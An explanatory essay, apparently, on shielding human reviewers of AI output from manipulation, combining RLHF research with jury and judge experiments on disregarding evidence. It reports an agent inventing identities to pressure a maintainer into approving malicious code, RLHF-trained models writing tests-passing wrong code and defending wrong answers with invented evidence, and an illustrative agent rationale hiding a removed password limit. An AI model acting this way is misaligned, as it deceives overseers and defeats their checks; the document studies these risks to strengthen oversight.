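# Protecting human reviewers from manipulation by the AI-generated material they review

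## What are reviewers being protected from?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often have a person review what a system produces before it is used. Reviewers are people who rate, approve or audit AI-generated material. They may pick the better of two chatbot answers, allow or refuse a command that an AI agent proposes to run, or examine work that an automated filter has marked as suspicious. They are useful only if they judge the material on its merits, but to do so they must read what the system under review wrote, which often includes an argument in the system's favour.

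### What reviewers do

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. The raters see the chatbot's work only through the text it produces.

Anyone who supervises an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps by running commands and editing files, has to approve its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests and could face dozens or hundreds of them a day. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of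 the time, or about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The exact rates may not carry over to engineers guarding their own systems, because the company was making the case for an automatic checker and testers in a practice environment had little to lose. Still, nobody had disguised the dangerous command as harmless, so the testers missed it through inattention, without any persuasive writing to mislead them.

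Auditors come in when something already looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, expects automated filters to do the first pass and a person to confirm before anyone takes a step with serious consequences. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists two difficulties: auditors will often not know the code, and nearly everything that reaches them will be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare problem. Their evidence is largely the agent's own code, comments and record of its work.

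Suppose customers of an online shop cannot log in. An AI coding agent proposes a forty-line change to the login code and supplies a rationale, which is an explanation or argument an AI system gives in support of its own output. According to the rationale, the agent has found the root cause, all 212 existing tests pass, and the change is safe to merge. The reviewer, who could be an approver or an auditor, is an engineer who did not write the login code and has twenty other changes waiting. The first two claims are true, but the third is false because the change also removes the limit on password attempts, which would let an attacker keep guessing passwords. No test covers the limit, and the rationale omits its removal.

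In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent under evaluation invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Why training can reward whatever convinces

An agent's rationale can mislead reviewers even if the agent doesn't intend it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a person approves it, and the score that stands in for that approval during training. Training pushes the model toward higher scores. If people have blind spots, the score reflects them, and a model can gain as much by exploiting a blind spot as by getting the answer right.

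To see whether this happens under ordinary training, they had people judge outputs from two small models, one answering questions about long passages and one writing programs, before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on reading, depending on the reward, and by 14 on programs, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a reward built for the task. On programs, the same rate rose by 18.3 points.

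The mechanism is clearest in the programming half of the study. Judges tended to check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong and harder to read but passed every test the judges devised. The model trained on the reading task learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Both models had seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the judges were hurried, so the percentages are a poor guide to a 2026 system. But the same incentive exists wherever a model is trained to win approval.

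How a slight human bias becomes a large machine one is a matter of arithmetic, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out for sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. In the idealised form of RLHF,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 55 times in 100. The standard formula for turning choices into rewards then puts the agreeing answer ahead by 0.2. A model that used to agree half the time will agree 73% of the time at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. (The numbers are an illustration; the formula is theirs.) With light training, the general condition is simple: if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, agreement increases. A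 model that was almost certain to correct the user anyway hardly changes, since there is little agreement to amplify.

Raters' approval explains only part of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 openly available models at successive stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims placed in the question, before anyone had rated anything. The tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint, including those trained only on example answers, not yet on preferences. So a developer could remove every bias from the raters and still have a somewhat sycophantic model.

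### The case for studying the people

If training passes reviewers' weaknesses on to the model, somebody has to find out what those weaknesses are. Irving and Askell (2019) made this argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* while working at OpenAI. One plan for aligning AI with human values was to ask people an enormous number of questions and train on the answers. People answer badly when they are biased, lack the relevant knowledge, or can't give a question as much thought as it needs. Finding out how badly they answer requires experiments on people, because better machine learning can't measure this.

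Irving and Askell suggested that debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a reviewer decides, amplifies the reviewer's existing strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer who can follow an argument they could not have invented may reach answers beyond their unaided ability. But a reviewer with strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, may accept a misleading source and then reject the argument that exposes it, and the AI systems will learn to supply misleading sources. Irving and Askell guessed that the method works only above some threshold of reviewer ability. They called this an intuition and did not know whether people are above the threshold.

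AI systems in 2019 could not yet sustain an argument in ordinary language, so "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed that people play the AI's part, debating questions whose answers the experimenters knew and the judge did not. In one informal trial, a layperson judging a debate between two computer scientists misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. The paper also suggested that real training might need thousands to tens of thousands of people making millions of short judgements. AI systems now argue fluently, so human stand-ins are no longer necessary, but it remains an open question whether human judges can reliably pick the honest side.

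AISI's agenda discusses this problem under the heading "systematic human error". It assumes that an output is in fact good or bad, even if nobody can tell immediately, and that the model knows more about the task than the people rating it. For example, raters may be unable to tell whether a program will run by reading it. Systematic errors are shared across raters, so they don't tend to cancel out in the average as random mistakes do, and they go into the training signal. AISI also observes that laypeople can judge how far to trust a human expert from tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. A model trained on approval may learn the tone without the knowledge that usually goes with it.

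### When influence is undue

A rationale is supposed to influence the reviewer. The problem is undue influence, where the material affects the decision more than its value as evidence warrants. In principle, one can calculate how much influence is warranted. Suppose 90% of the coding agent's changes are sound, and it describes 95% of its sound changes and half of its faulty ones as safe to merge. That description should then raise a reviewer's confidence that a change is sound from 90% to about 94%. A reviewer whose confidence rises to 99% has given the description too much weight. If the agent describes every change this way, the description should not affect the reviewer's confidence at all.

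Manipulation is a narrower idea. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they survive scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. An agent that points the engineer to the line that caused the login fault is using rational persuasion. If it invents a test result, it is manipulating the engineer, and more exactly deceiving them, because it plants a false belief. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues distinguish both persuasion and manipulation from coercion, which takes options away, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented. Their definition requires manipulation to be deliberate. The concept is more useful here without that condition, because it makes no difference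 to the engineer whether the agent had a plan or had merely been rewarded for persuasive mistakes.

Measuring the harm requires looking at reviewers' decisions rather than counting manipulative passages. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

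Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to contrary information. An engineer shows this bias if they notice an odd deletion in the login code but move on because the agent marked the change as safe. An engineer who already suspected the login timer, and stops reading on finding the same explanation in the agent's rationale, shows confirmation bias instead. The EU's AI Act defines automation bias as a possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rules for one large group of these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act names no other psychological bias, although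 overseers are also prone to others, such as confirmation bias. They fear that providers will treat printing a notice as enough to meet the duty to keep overseers aware. They also warn that overseers may make the opposite error and learn to discount the machine even when it is right.

### Three routes to a wrong decision

Some material should not affect the reviewer's judgment at all. If the agent had added that the engineer's manager was impatient for the fix, or had praised the engineer's earlier reviews, neither remark would bear on whether the code is sound. In principle, the remedy is simply to keep such remarks from the reviewer or get the reviewer to ignore them.

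True material can also mislead because of how it is presented. All 212 tests do pass, and that is evidence the reviewer should consider, but the statement misleads because nothing beside it mentions that no test covers the password limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of patients who seem more willing to have an operation when a surgeon says it has a 90% survival rate than when the surgeon says it has a 10% fatality rate. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing the more reassuring wording is manipulation, but it affects the patient's decision either way. Deleting the statement about the tests would be a poor remedy, since the reviewer would still not know that the password limit is untested.

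Reviewers may also defer to a source they believe knows better. The engineer reads the forty lines, feels uneasy about one, reflects that the agent writes better login code than anyone on the team, and approves. This is the hardest of the three to deal with, because deferring to a better-informed source is usually sensible. An engineer who overruled the agent at every doubt might well make more mistakes. Deference does harm when the agent is wrong, so the figure to watch is over-reliance, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer accepts. A source can also make people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the source instead, which is one of the encyclopedia's standard examples of manipulation.

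One rationale can work by all three routes at once, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

### The comparison with a court

Courts have worked on a version of this problem for centuries. Jurors decide the facts, but a judge acts as gatekeeper, deciding what evidence they see. Under *Rule 104* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible and must hold some of these hearings, such as those about confessions, where the jury cannot hear them. The reason, according to a committee note to *Rule 103*, is that excluding evidence is likely to be "a pointless procedure" if the jury learns of it anyway. The note implies that jurors cannot be counted on to disregard evidence when asked.

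*Rule 403* of the Federal Rules of Evidence comes close to a legal definition of undue influence. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. The drafters used "unfair prejudice" to mean a tendency to suggest a decision "on an improper basis". Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it damages one side's case. If it were, as the commentary *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* notes, a confession would be the first evidence excluded. Likewise, an AI-generated rationale is objectionable if it encourages approval on an improper basis, but not merely because it makes approval more likely.

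The comparison between jurors and reviewers fails in at least three ways. One is that courts exclude some evidence for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, the law protects conversations between lawyers and clients so that people can speak freely to their lawyers, even though those conversations may be perfectly reliable evidence. A juror who relies on such evidence disobeys the court but may reach a more accurate verdict. A reviewer's goal is nearly always accuracy, so experiments that measure whether jurors obey do not directly measure what a reviewer needs.

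An AI system can also be trained against its reviewers. Trial lawyers learn what works on juries slowly, over a career. RLHF adjusts the model after each batch of verdicts, which sometimes come from the same people who will read its next argument. Training can make the model best at finding a weakness that leads to only an occasional bad verdict in court. Findings about jurors may therefore understate the danger.

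The last difference is volume. A jury sits once, and in most trials nobody ever learns for certain whether it was right. A reviewer who makes thousands of decisions gets tired and comes to expect that everything is fine, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. But with that many decisions, an organisation can mix in seeded cases, items whose correct answer it already knows, such as Anthropic's swapped command. It can then find out how often its reviewers go wrong and whether a new safeguard helps.

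## Can people set aside evidence they have been told to ignore?

The easiest way to protect reviewers is to tell them what to ignore. An organisation could tell the engineer checking the login change to ignore the agent's flattery, or to set aside its rationale and judge only the code. Courts have used this remedy for generations to deal with inadmissible evidence, which is information that a court rules may not count towards the verdict. Judges try to keep such evidence from jurors, but sometimes a witness mentions it anyway. The judge then gives an instruction to disregard, which tells jurors to ignore what they have heard.

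American appeal courts presume that jurors obey instructions to ignore evidence, though few lawyers seem to believe it. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), the law professor Sklansky recounts that Justice Robert Jackson called the assumption "unmitigated fiction" and that another judge, Jerome Frank, compared these instructions to phrases for driving out evil spirits. Sklansky thinks the scorn is overdone. Psychologists have run experiments on the question since the 1950s, and much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the results.

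### One trial, three groups

In a typical experiment, researchers present a simulated trial to mock jurors, research participants who give a verdict. They randomly assign the participants to three groups. The first never learns of the disputed evidence, the second hears it and may use it, and the third hears it before the judge tells them to disregard it. The trial is otherwise identical, so if the verdicts differ by more than chance would produce, the cause is either the evidence or the judge's instruction.

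Suppose 30% of jurors convict when they never hear the evidence, 70% convict when they may use it, and 50% convict after the instruction. (These figures are invented.) The evidence adds 40 percentage points when jurors are free to use it, and the instruction takes back 20 of them:

share of the effect removed = (admitted − disregarded) ÷ (admitted − never heard) = (70 − 50) ÷ (70 − 30) = 50%.

A writer could truthfully report either that this instruction failed, because 50% is more than 30%, or that it worked, because 50% is less than 70%.

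If the conviction rate after the instruction fell to 30%, the instruction would have worked completely, and if it stayed at 70%, the instruction would have had no effect. A rate above 70% would mean the instruction had backfired, leading jurors to give the evidence extra weight. A rate below 30% would mean jurors had overcorrected, favouring the defendant more than if they had never heard the evidence. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), found published examples of each of these patterns.

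Some experiments leave out a group that is allowed to use the evidence. Sklansky says this is like testing a drug by giving it to sick people and comparing them only with people who were never ill. Such a test can show that the cure is incomplete, but not whether the drug helps.

### What jurors do

The University of Chicago Jury Project ran one of the earliest experiments, and writers still cite it as the standard example of an instruction backfiring. Thirty mock juries listened to a recording of a trial in which an injured passenger sued the driver of another car. Wistrich and colleagues report that juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned the driver had no insurance, and $37,000 when they learned the driver was insured and no one objected. When a lawyer objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told jurors to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000.

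The instruction appeared to more than triple the effect of the insurance, from $4,000 to $13,000. But with thirty juries, each group had only about ten, and a few generous juries could move an average that far. Another problem is that jurors in the comparison group knew the driver had no insurance, rather than knowing nothing about it, and may have kept the award down because the driver would have to pay it personally.

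Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed a videotaped trial to 288 mock jurors, who gave verdicts alone and then again as groups after deliberating. The researchers varied both the evidence and the judge's instructions. Inadmissible evidence changed verdicts when it favoured acquittal but not when it favoured conviction. Sklansky counts this as a half success because jurors obeyed the instruction to ignore evidence that helped the prosecution, though not evidence that helped the defence. Wistrich and colleagues report that the instruction had no effect on either kind. If they are right, the study does not show even a half success, because the evidence favouring conviction would not have changed verdicts without the instruction either.

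Jonathan Casper and colleagues studied how mock jurors decide cases about police searches. The law judges a search by what the officers knew beforehand, so what they found should not matter. Wistrich and colleagues report that the outcome of the search still affected jurors' decisions. This finding doesn't show how much more the outcome would have affected them if they had been free to consider it.

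Sklansky lists 33 published experiments on mock jurors, with widely varying results. In at least five, an objection or an instruction to ignore evidence seems to have increased its influence. In others, jurors obeyed fully, or obeyed only under particular conditions. Even researchers who used nearly the same design as an earlier experiment generally failed to get the same result. The content of the evidence may explain some of the variation. In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual.

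Because the results vary so much, it makes more sense to pool them in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, than to rely on any one study. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) did this in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, which covers 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to disregard it did not eliminate this effect. Steblay and colleagues described the remaining effect as "small" but "quite robust", meaning that it appeared consistently when they combined the studies.

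Steblay and colleagues also looked at evidence that one side objects to and the judge then allows. The dispute drew attention to the evidence and had a significant effect on verdicts. Jurors apparently infer from an objection that the evidence matters, and when the judge overrules the objection, they also learn that they may use the evidence.

This complicates the three-group design. Suppose the conviction rate is 30% without the evidence, 60% when jurors hear it without objection, and 70% when the judge admits it over an objection. An instruction that lowers the rate to 50% then seems to remove half of the evidence's effect when compared with the 70% rate, but only a third when compared with the 60% rate. A lawyer deciding whether to object, or a manager deciding whether to warn reviewers about a passage, needs the second comparison. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard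 Inadmissible Evidence?*, included it in their hypothetical murder trial. Their participants either never heard the evidence, heard it without objection, heard it with the usual instruction, or heard it with the instruction and some additional help.

Before a trial starts, jurors can also learn things from the news that they should not know. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a meta-analysis of 98 effects, found that coverage hostile to the defendant increased perceptions of guilt and favourable coverage reduced them. The size of the effect varied with factors including the type of crime and whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries. Ruva and Coy, in *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, found effects in both directions among 495 mock jurors before they deliberated.

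Scholars disagree about how much pretrial publicity matters in real trials. Jon Bruschke, a communications scholar, argues that the strong version of the claim is massively overstated, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. The experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a courtroom, where jurors may hear weeks of other evidence. Many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read about a case, but they are typically wrong, according to *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024). A reviewer's claim to have ignored a persuasive rationale therefore also deserves caution.

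### What judges do

Reviewers are often specialists, so judges may be a better comparison than jurors. Judges know the rules of evidence, understand the reasons for them and apply them daily. When a judge decides a case without a jury, appeal courts generally presume that any inadmissible evidence the judge heard did not affect the decision.

In 1994, Landsman and Rakos tested 88 judges and 104 jurors on a civil injury claim. The inadmissible evidence was that the defendant had taken safety measures after the injury. (Courts exclude such evidence so that fixing a danger can't be used against the person who fixed it.) The materials said that another judge had already excluded the evidence, but it influenced the judges about as much as the jurors. Wistrich and colleagues regard the experiment as helpful but preliminary. It covered only one kind of evidence, and judges normally make such rulings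 themselves, so they might resist one made by somebody else.

Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and two law professors then ran a larger set of experiments with 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. For each of seven cases they wrote, some judges read a version without the inadmissible information and others read the same version with it added. In most of the cases, the judges who saw the information ruled on its admissibility before deciding the outcome. They excluded it themselves, so nobody had to tell them to disregard it.

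**Settlement demands.** Judges had to set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm to a delivery company's truck. Some had learned during failed settlement talks how much the teacher would accept, and the materials reminded them that this was inadmissible. Judges who heard a demand for $175,000 awarded $612,000 on average, while those who heard no figure awarded almost $1.4 million. In a separate comparison, judges who heard a demand for $10 million awarded $2.2 million on average, while those who heard no figure awarded $808,000.

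A few enormous awards inflate those averages. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one. The two groups that heard no figure also differed by almost $600,000 on average, although they had read nearly the same case. Still, both demands moved low, middling and high awards in the expected direction, so a few unusual judges cannot fully explain the effect.

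A consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. Of the 45 judges who saw only the admissible evidence, 25 (56%) found for him. Other judges also heard a recording in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Twenty-four of them ruled the conversation privileged and so had to ignore it, but only 7 (29%) found for him. Twelve ruled that the studio could have the recording, and 3 (25%) found for him. The judges who excluded the recording therefore found for him about as often as those who allowed it.

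**Sexual history.** In a sexual assault case, 27 of 55 judges (49%) convicted when they knew nothing of the complainant's sexual history. Among judges who learned of it, 7 of the 35 who excluded it (20%) convicted, compared with 1 of the 13 who admitted it (8%). The researchers had first tested a version with weaker prosecution evidence on other judges, but only 4 of 33 convicted even without the history, which left little room to detect a drop.

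In both cases, the researchers randomly chose which judges would see the information, but the judges decided for themselves whether to exclude it. Those who excluded it may have thought it less important from the start. Comparing all the judges who saw it, whatever they ruled, with those who did not avoids this problem. Of the judges who heard the recording, 28% found for the consultant, compared with 56% of those who did not hear it. In the assault case, 17% of the judges who saw the information convicted, compared with 49% of those who did not. The information certainly affected the judges' decisions, but it is less clear whether excluding it weakened the effect, because so few judges admitted it as evidence.

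In one experiment, judges set damages for a mechanic after a faulty machine ruined his arm. Judges who knew nothing of his past awarded $778,000 on average, with a median of $500,000. Those who learned of his old convictions for swindling elderly people, and ruled that evidence inadmissible, awarded $685,000 on average, with a median of $400,000. This is the weakest of the five positive results, and chance could plausibly have produced it.

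In one experiment, judges sentenced a hypothetical drug offender who faced 78 to 97 months in prison under the sentencing guidelines. Prosecutors had promised not to use anything he told them against him, but then tried to use his admission that he had helped to make drugs in a way that endangered a teenager. Of the 13 judges who had not heard the admission, 12 gave the minimum of 78 months and one went below the permitted range. Of the 15 who heard it, 13 correctly refused to count it, but only 6 of those 13 gave the minimum. The average sentence among the 13 was 85.9 months, almost eight months above the minimum.

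Judges considered a case in which a police officer thought he smelled drugs in a parked car. One group had to say whether they would have issued a warrant to search it, and 11 of 46 (24%) would have. The other group learned that the officer had searched the car without a warrant and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon. They had to decide whether the evidence was admissible, which depended on the same grounds for suspicion, and 13 of 47 (28%) admitted it. Knowing what was in the car made no detectable difference to the judges' decisions.

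A robbery suspect asked twice for a lawyer, but the police kept questioning him until he confessed. His confession included a detail the police had not told him. Of the 53 judges who excluded the confession, 11 (21%) convicted him, compared with 9 (18%) of the 51 who never saw it.

The last two results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the judges were unaffected. If the search result had raised the rate by ten percentage points, the experiment would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the change, and the confession experiment would have had about a one in four chance of detecting a change of that size. Both experiments were large enough to rule out, with fair confidence, effects as big as those of the lawyer's recording and the sexual history.

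It is also unclear why judges did better here. Both cases involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges care more about those rights than about lawyer-client confidentiality. They suggest that the prospect of an appeal may have made the difference. A higher court can overturn a conviction or a ruling on a search, but it rarely changes an award of damages and cannot overturn an acquittal. They say they would need more data to confirm this explanation. If it is right, an organisation might help its reviewers set aside evidence by having someone check their decisions.

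### Unable or unwilling?

The consultant's admission to his lawyer was the best evidence in the case, and a judge who cared only about reaching the right answer would have used it. When the excluded evidence is reliable, as it was here, an experiment cannot easily distinguish people who try to ignore it and fail from people who never try.

Some results suggest that jurors choose whether to ignore evidence. Kassin and Sommers found that jurors disregarded a recording when the judge called it inaudible, but much less so when the judge said that the police had obtained it illegally. In another experiment on Sklansky's list, jurors ignored an inadmissible wiretap only if the charge was serious. If jurors could not control the evidence's effect on them, that effect should not depend on the judge's reason or on the charge. They seem more likely to have asked themselves whether obeying would be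 fair.

Wistrich and colleagues think that their judges were mostly unable, rather than unwilling, to disregard the evidence. Many kinds of experiments find that people struggle to disregard information, and they believe that most judges try to follow the rules. Their best argument comes from the settlement demands. A judge who secretly preferred justice to the rules of evidence might convict a robber who had confessed, but that preference does not obviously explain giving the same injured teacher less money because he had asked for less. However, they concede that a demand may reveal how badly a plaintiff believes he has been hurt, so a judge might think it informative and use it on purpose.

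An experiment by Golding and Hauselt (1994), which Wistrich and colleagues describe, separates the two explanations more cleanly. Students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. The average was 9.33 among students who had heard nothing bad about her and 6.58 among those who had heard an accomplice of the researchers speak badly of her. When the accomplice added that she probably shouldn't have passed the story on, the average was 6.71. When the accomplice instead said she had confused the assistant with someone else, the average recovered only partly, to 8.09.

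The gossip lowered the teaching assistant's score by 2.75 points. Asking people to ignore it restored about 5% of that loss, while telling them it was false restored about 55%. The remaining 45% looks like inability, since nobody had a reason to keep using a story about a different person, unless some students didn't believe the correction. The difference between 5% and 55% looks like unwillingness, because people kept using the gossip as long as they thought it was true. One small experiment can't establish these proportions for jurors or reviewers, but it suggests that people are partly unable and partly unwilling to ignore what they have been told to ignore.

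Reviewers may be unwilling to ignore evidence or unable to, and the two problems call for different responses. An engineer who has been asked to ignore a true report that all 212 tests passed will probably use it anyway, so the organisation would do better to supply what the report leaves out. A reviewer has no good reason to disobey an instruction to ignore flattery or an invented test result. Explaining why such material is worthless should deal with most of the unwillingness, but the material may still have some influence that the reviewer can't remove and may not notice.

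Most of the evidence in the experiments with judges was informative, so the experiments probably overstate how hard it is to ignore something worthless. The old criminal record is an exception, because courts exclude old convictions that they expect to mislead. It also had the least clear effect on the judges. That is only one case, and the researchers did not set out to make this comparison.

### How well does an instruction need to work?

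Sklansky defends instructions to disregard evidence by distinguishing disregarding from forgetting. Nobody can forget on command, and trying to forget something tends to keep it in mind. But a judge who tells jurors to disregard a remark is only asking them to leave it out of their reasons for the verdict. People do this whenever they apply a rule under which only some facts count. He argues that if they couldn't, that would threaten the idea of law as well as the jury.

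He also argues that the experiments are biased toward finding that instructions fail. Many had no comparison group that was free to use the evidence. Some gave jurors instructions that made little sense. In one, the judge excluded a police officer's testimony because the stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer had observed about the defendant. In another, jurors in a robbery trial could use an earlier conviction only to help decide who had committed the robbery, which is the inference that the rule limiting such evidence exists to prevent. Some researchers also treated a difference too small for their experiment to detect as proof that there was none.

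He finds the same slant in how scholars report the results. An experiment at the London School of Economics in 1973 found that jurors were more likely to convict a defendant who had a record for a similar offence, and that telling them to disregard the record removed this effect completely. This held in both a rape case and a theft case. Later writers variously reported that the instruction had worked only in the rape case, that it had slightly reduced the effect, or that it had done nothing.

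These criticisms are mostly fair, and they rule out the claim that instructions never work. Steblay and colleagues expected instructions to be ineffective and counterproductive, but found that the evidence jurors were told to ignore had only a small remaining influence. Sklansky concludes that instructions work, but imperfectly. That conclusion fits the jury experiments better than Jackson's scorn or the courts' presumption.

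It fits the judges less well. Those who excluded the consultant's recording were about as hard on him as those who allowed it, as one would expect if their ruling had very little effect. The numbers are small, and Sklansky could reasonably apply his own statistical point here, that failing to find a benefit doesn't show there was none. But the same point applies to several of the successes on his list, which are also experiments that failed to detect a leftover effect and may have been too small to do so.

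Part of Sklansky's case depends on deliberation, which most reviewers lack. When one juror mentions forbidden evidence, the others can object. Kerwin and Shaffer found in 1994 that deliberating juries followed an instruction that individual jurors followed only in part. According to Sklansky, the juries' verdicts changed but the jurors' private beliefs did not. This may be enough for a court, because only the verdict counts. Reviewers who work alone have no colleagues to object. If a reviewer still privately believes the agent's account of a bug, they may reject the agent's code change as instructed, then look less carefully at the next one.

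Sklansky's standard for success is the hardest part to apply to chatbot training. He asks whether the errors that remain after an instruction add noticeably to the other imperfections of a jury trial. A small leftover effect is tolerable by that test, but it may not be in chatbot training, which can magnify a small bias. Suppose raters prefer an agreeable wrong answer 60 times in 100, and an instruction cuts this to 55. That removes half of the bias, which would be a respectable result in court. Under the idealised formula for RLHF, strong enough training can raise the odds in those preferences (60 to 40, or 55 to 45) to the tenth power. A model that began by giving the agreeable wrong answer half the time would then give it 98% of the time without the instruction and 88% of the time with it.

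## Why do instructions to disregard fail, and what improves them?

Instructions to disregard evidence fail partly because people are unwilling to ignore evidence they believe is true. Psychologists have also proposed three mechanisms that could make an instruction fail. Trying to suppress a thought may keep it active, forbidding something may make it more appealing, and evidence may change how people interpret the rest of a case before they are told to ignore it. A remedy for one of these mechanisms may not work on another.

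### Trying not to think about it

Suppose the engineer reviewing the login change has read that it is "safe to merge", and a manager then tells them to put that claim out of their mind. The engineer has to turn their attention to something else and also check from time to time that the claim hasn't returned, which requires keeping it available for comparison. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this an ironic process. If tiredness or another task disrupts the effort to think about something else, the checking brings up the thought the engineer wanted to avoid.

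In Wegner's best-known experiment, which Wistrich and colleagues describe, students who were told not to think of a white bear still reported thinking of one more than once a minute. Suppressing the thought also made them think of it more often in a later session, when they no longer had to avoid it.

The theory predicts that instructions will be least effective when jurors are busy or tired. Sandberg and colleagues cite some support from an experiment with a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words and a word already on their mind tends to slow them down. Participants under a heavier mental load were more responsive to the inadmissible evidence. But jurors can disregard evidence without forgetting it, so the theory explains a bad verdict only if paying more attention to the evidence leads them to give it more weight, which the white bear experiment did not test.

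### Wanting what is forbidden

Reactance is the technical name for what most people call reverse psychology. When people lose an option they felt free to choose, they resent the loss and value the option more. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which a piece of music became more attractive once it was no longer available. In another, people who had supported a position largely reversed themselves when told they had "no choice" but to agree with it.

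If reactance is at work, a stern instruction should do worse than a mild one, and Sandberg and colleagues cite jury research in which strong admonitions did provoke more resistance. Reactance should also disappear when nobody is giving orders. Yet many of the judges in the experiments by Wistrich and colleagues excluded the evidence themselves, and that evidence still seems to have affected their decisions. Reactance may explain why some instructions backfire on jurors, but it can't be the main reason that judges fail to disregard evidence.

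### Evidence that has already done its work

According to the coherence account, the damage happens before the judge gives the instruction. A juror who hears a confession forms a rough story in which the defendant is guilty, then interprets ambiguous evidence to fit it, so that a nervous manner becomes a sign of guilt. After the judge strikes out the confession, the nervous manner still seems incriminating, and the juror is entitled to consider it. The juror can therefore follow the instruction exactly and still convict.

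Solomon Asch showed in 1946 that what people learn first about someone can change how they interpret what they learn next. He described a person to one group as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and gave another group the same words in reverse order. People who heard "intelligent" first took "impulsive" and "critical" as fairly good qualities, while those who heard "envious" first took them as bad ones.

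Something similar happens with legal evidence. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes an experiment in which Carlson and Russo gave 248 students the papers from a mock civil or criminal case. As they read, the students noted which side each item helped and which verdict they favoured. All of them had watched a video made for real jurors that asked them not to form hasty opinions, but three quarters still showed some distortion before they reached a decision. *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) describes the usual result, known as a coherence shift, in which people given a case with compelling arguments on both sides still reach confident, one-sided decisions.

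Lee Ross and colleagues studied what happens when the original information is withdrawn. They asked students to pick out the genuine suicide notes from a set of ten, then told some they had done very well and others they had done badly. Later they admitted that all the notes were fake, so the scores meant nothing. Students given high scores still expected to do well at a real version of the task, and those given low scores expected to do badly. By then, many had found an explanation for their score. One had decided that she was good at the task because she enjoyed the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself, and she still had that reason after the score was withdrawn.

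On this account, discrediting evidence should help only in part, as it did with the gossip about the teaching assistant, and people should be poor judges of how much the evidence affected them. This is also the most worrying account for reviewers of AI output, because Ross's students had to invent their own explanations, while an AI-generated rationale provides one. An engineer who reads that the login timer was the root cause may assume the password limit was deleted as routine cleanup, and may still assume so after setting the rationale aside.

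### Giving people a reason

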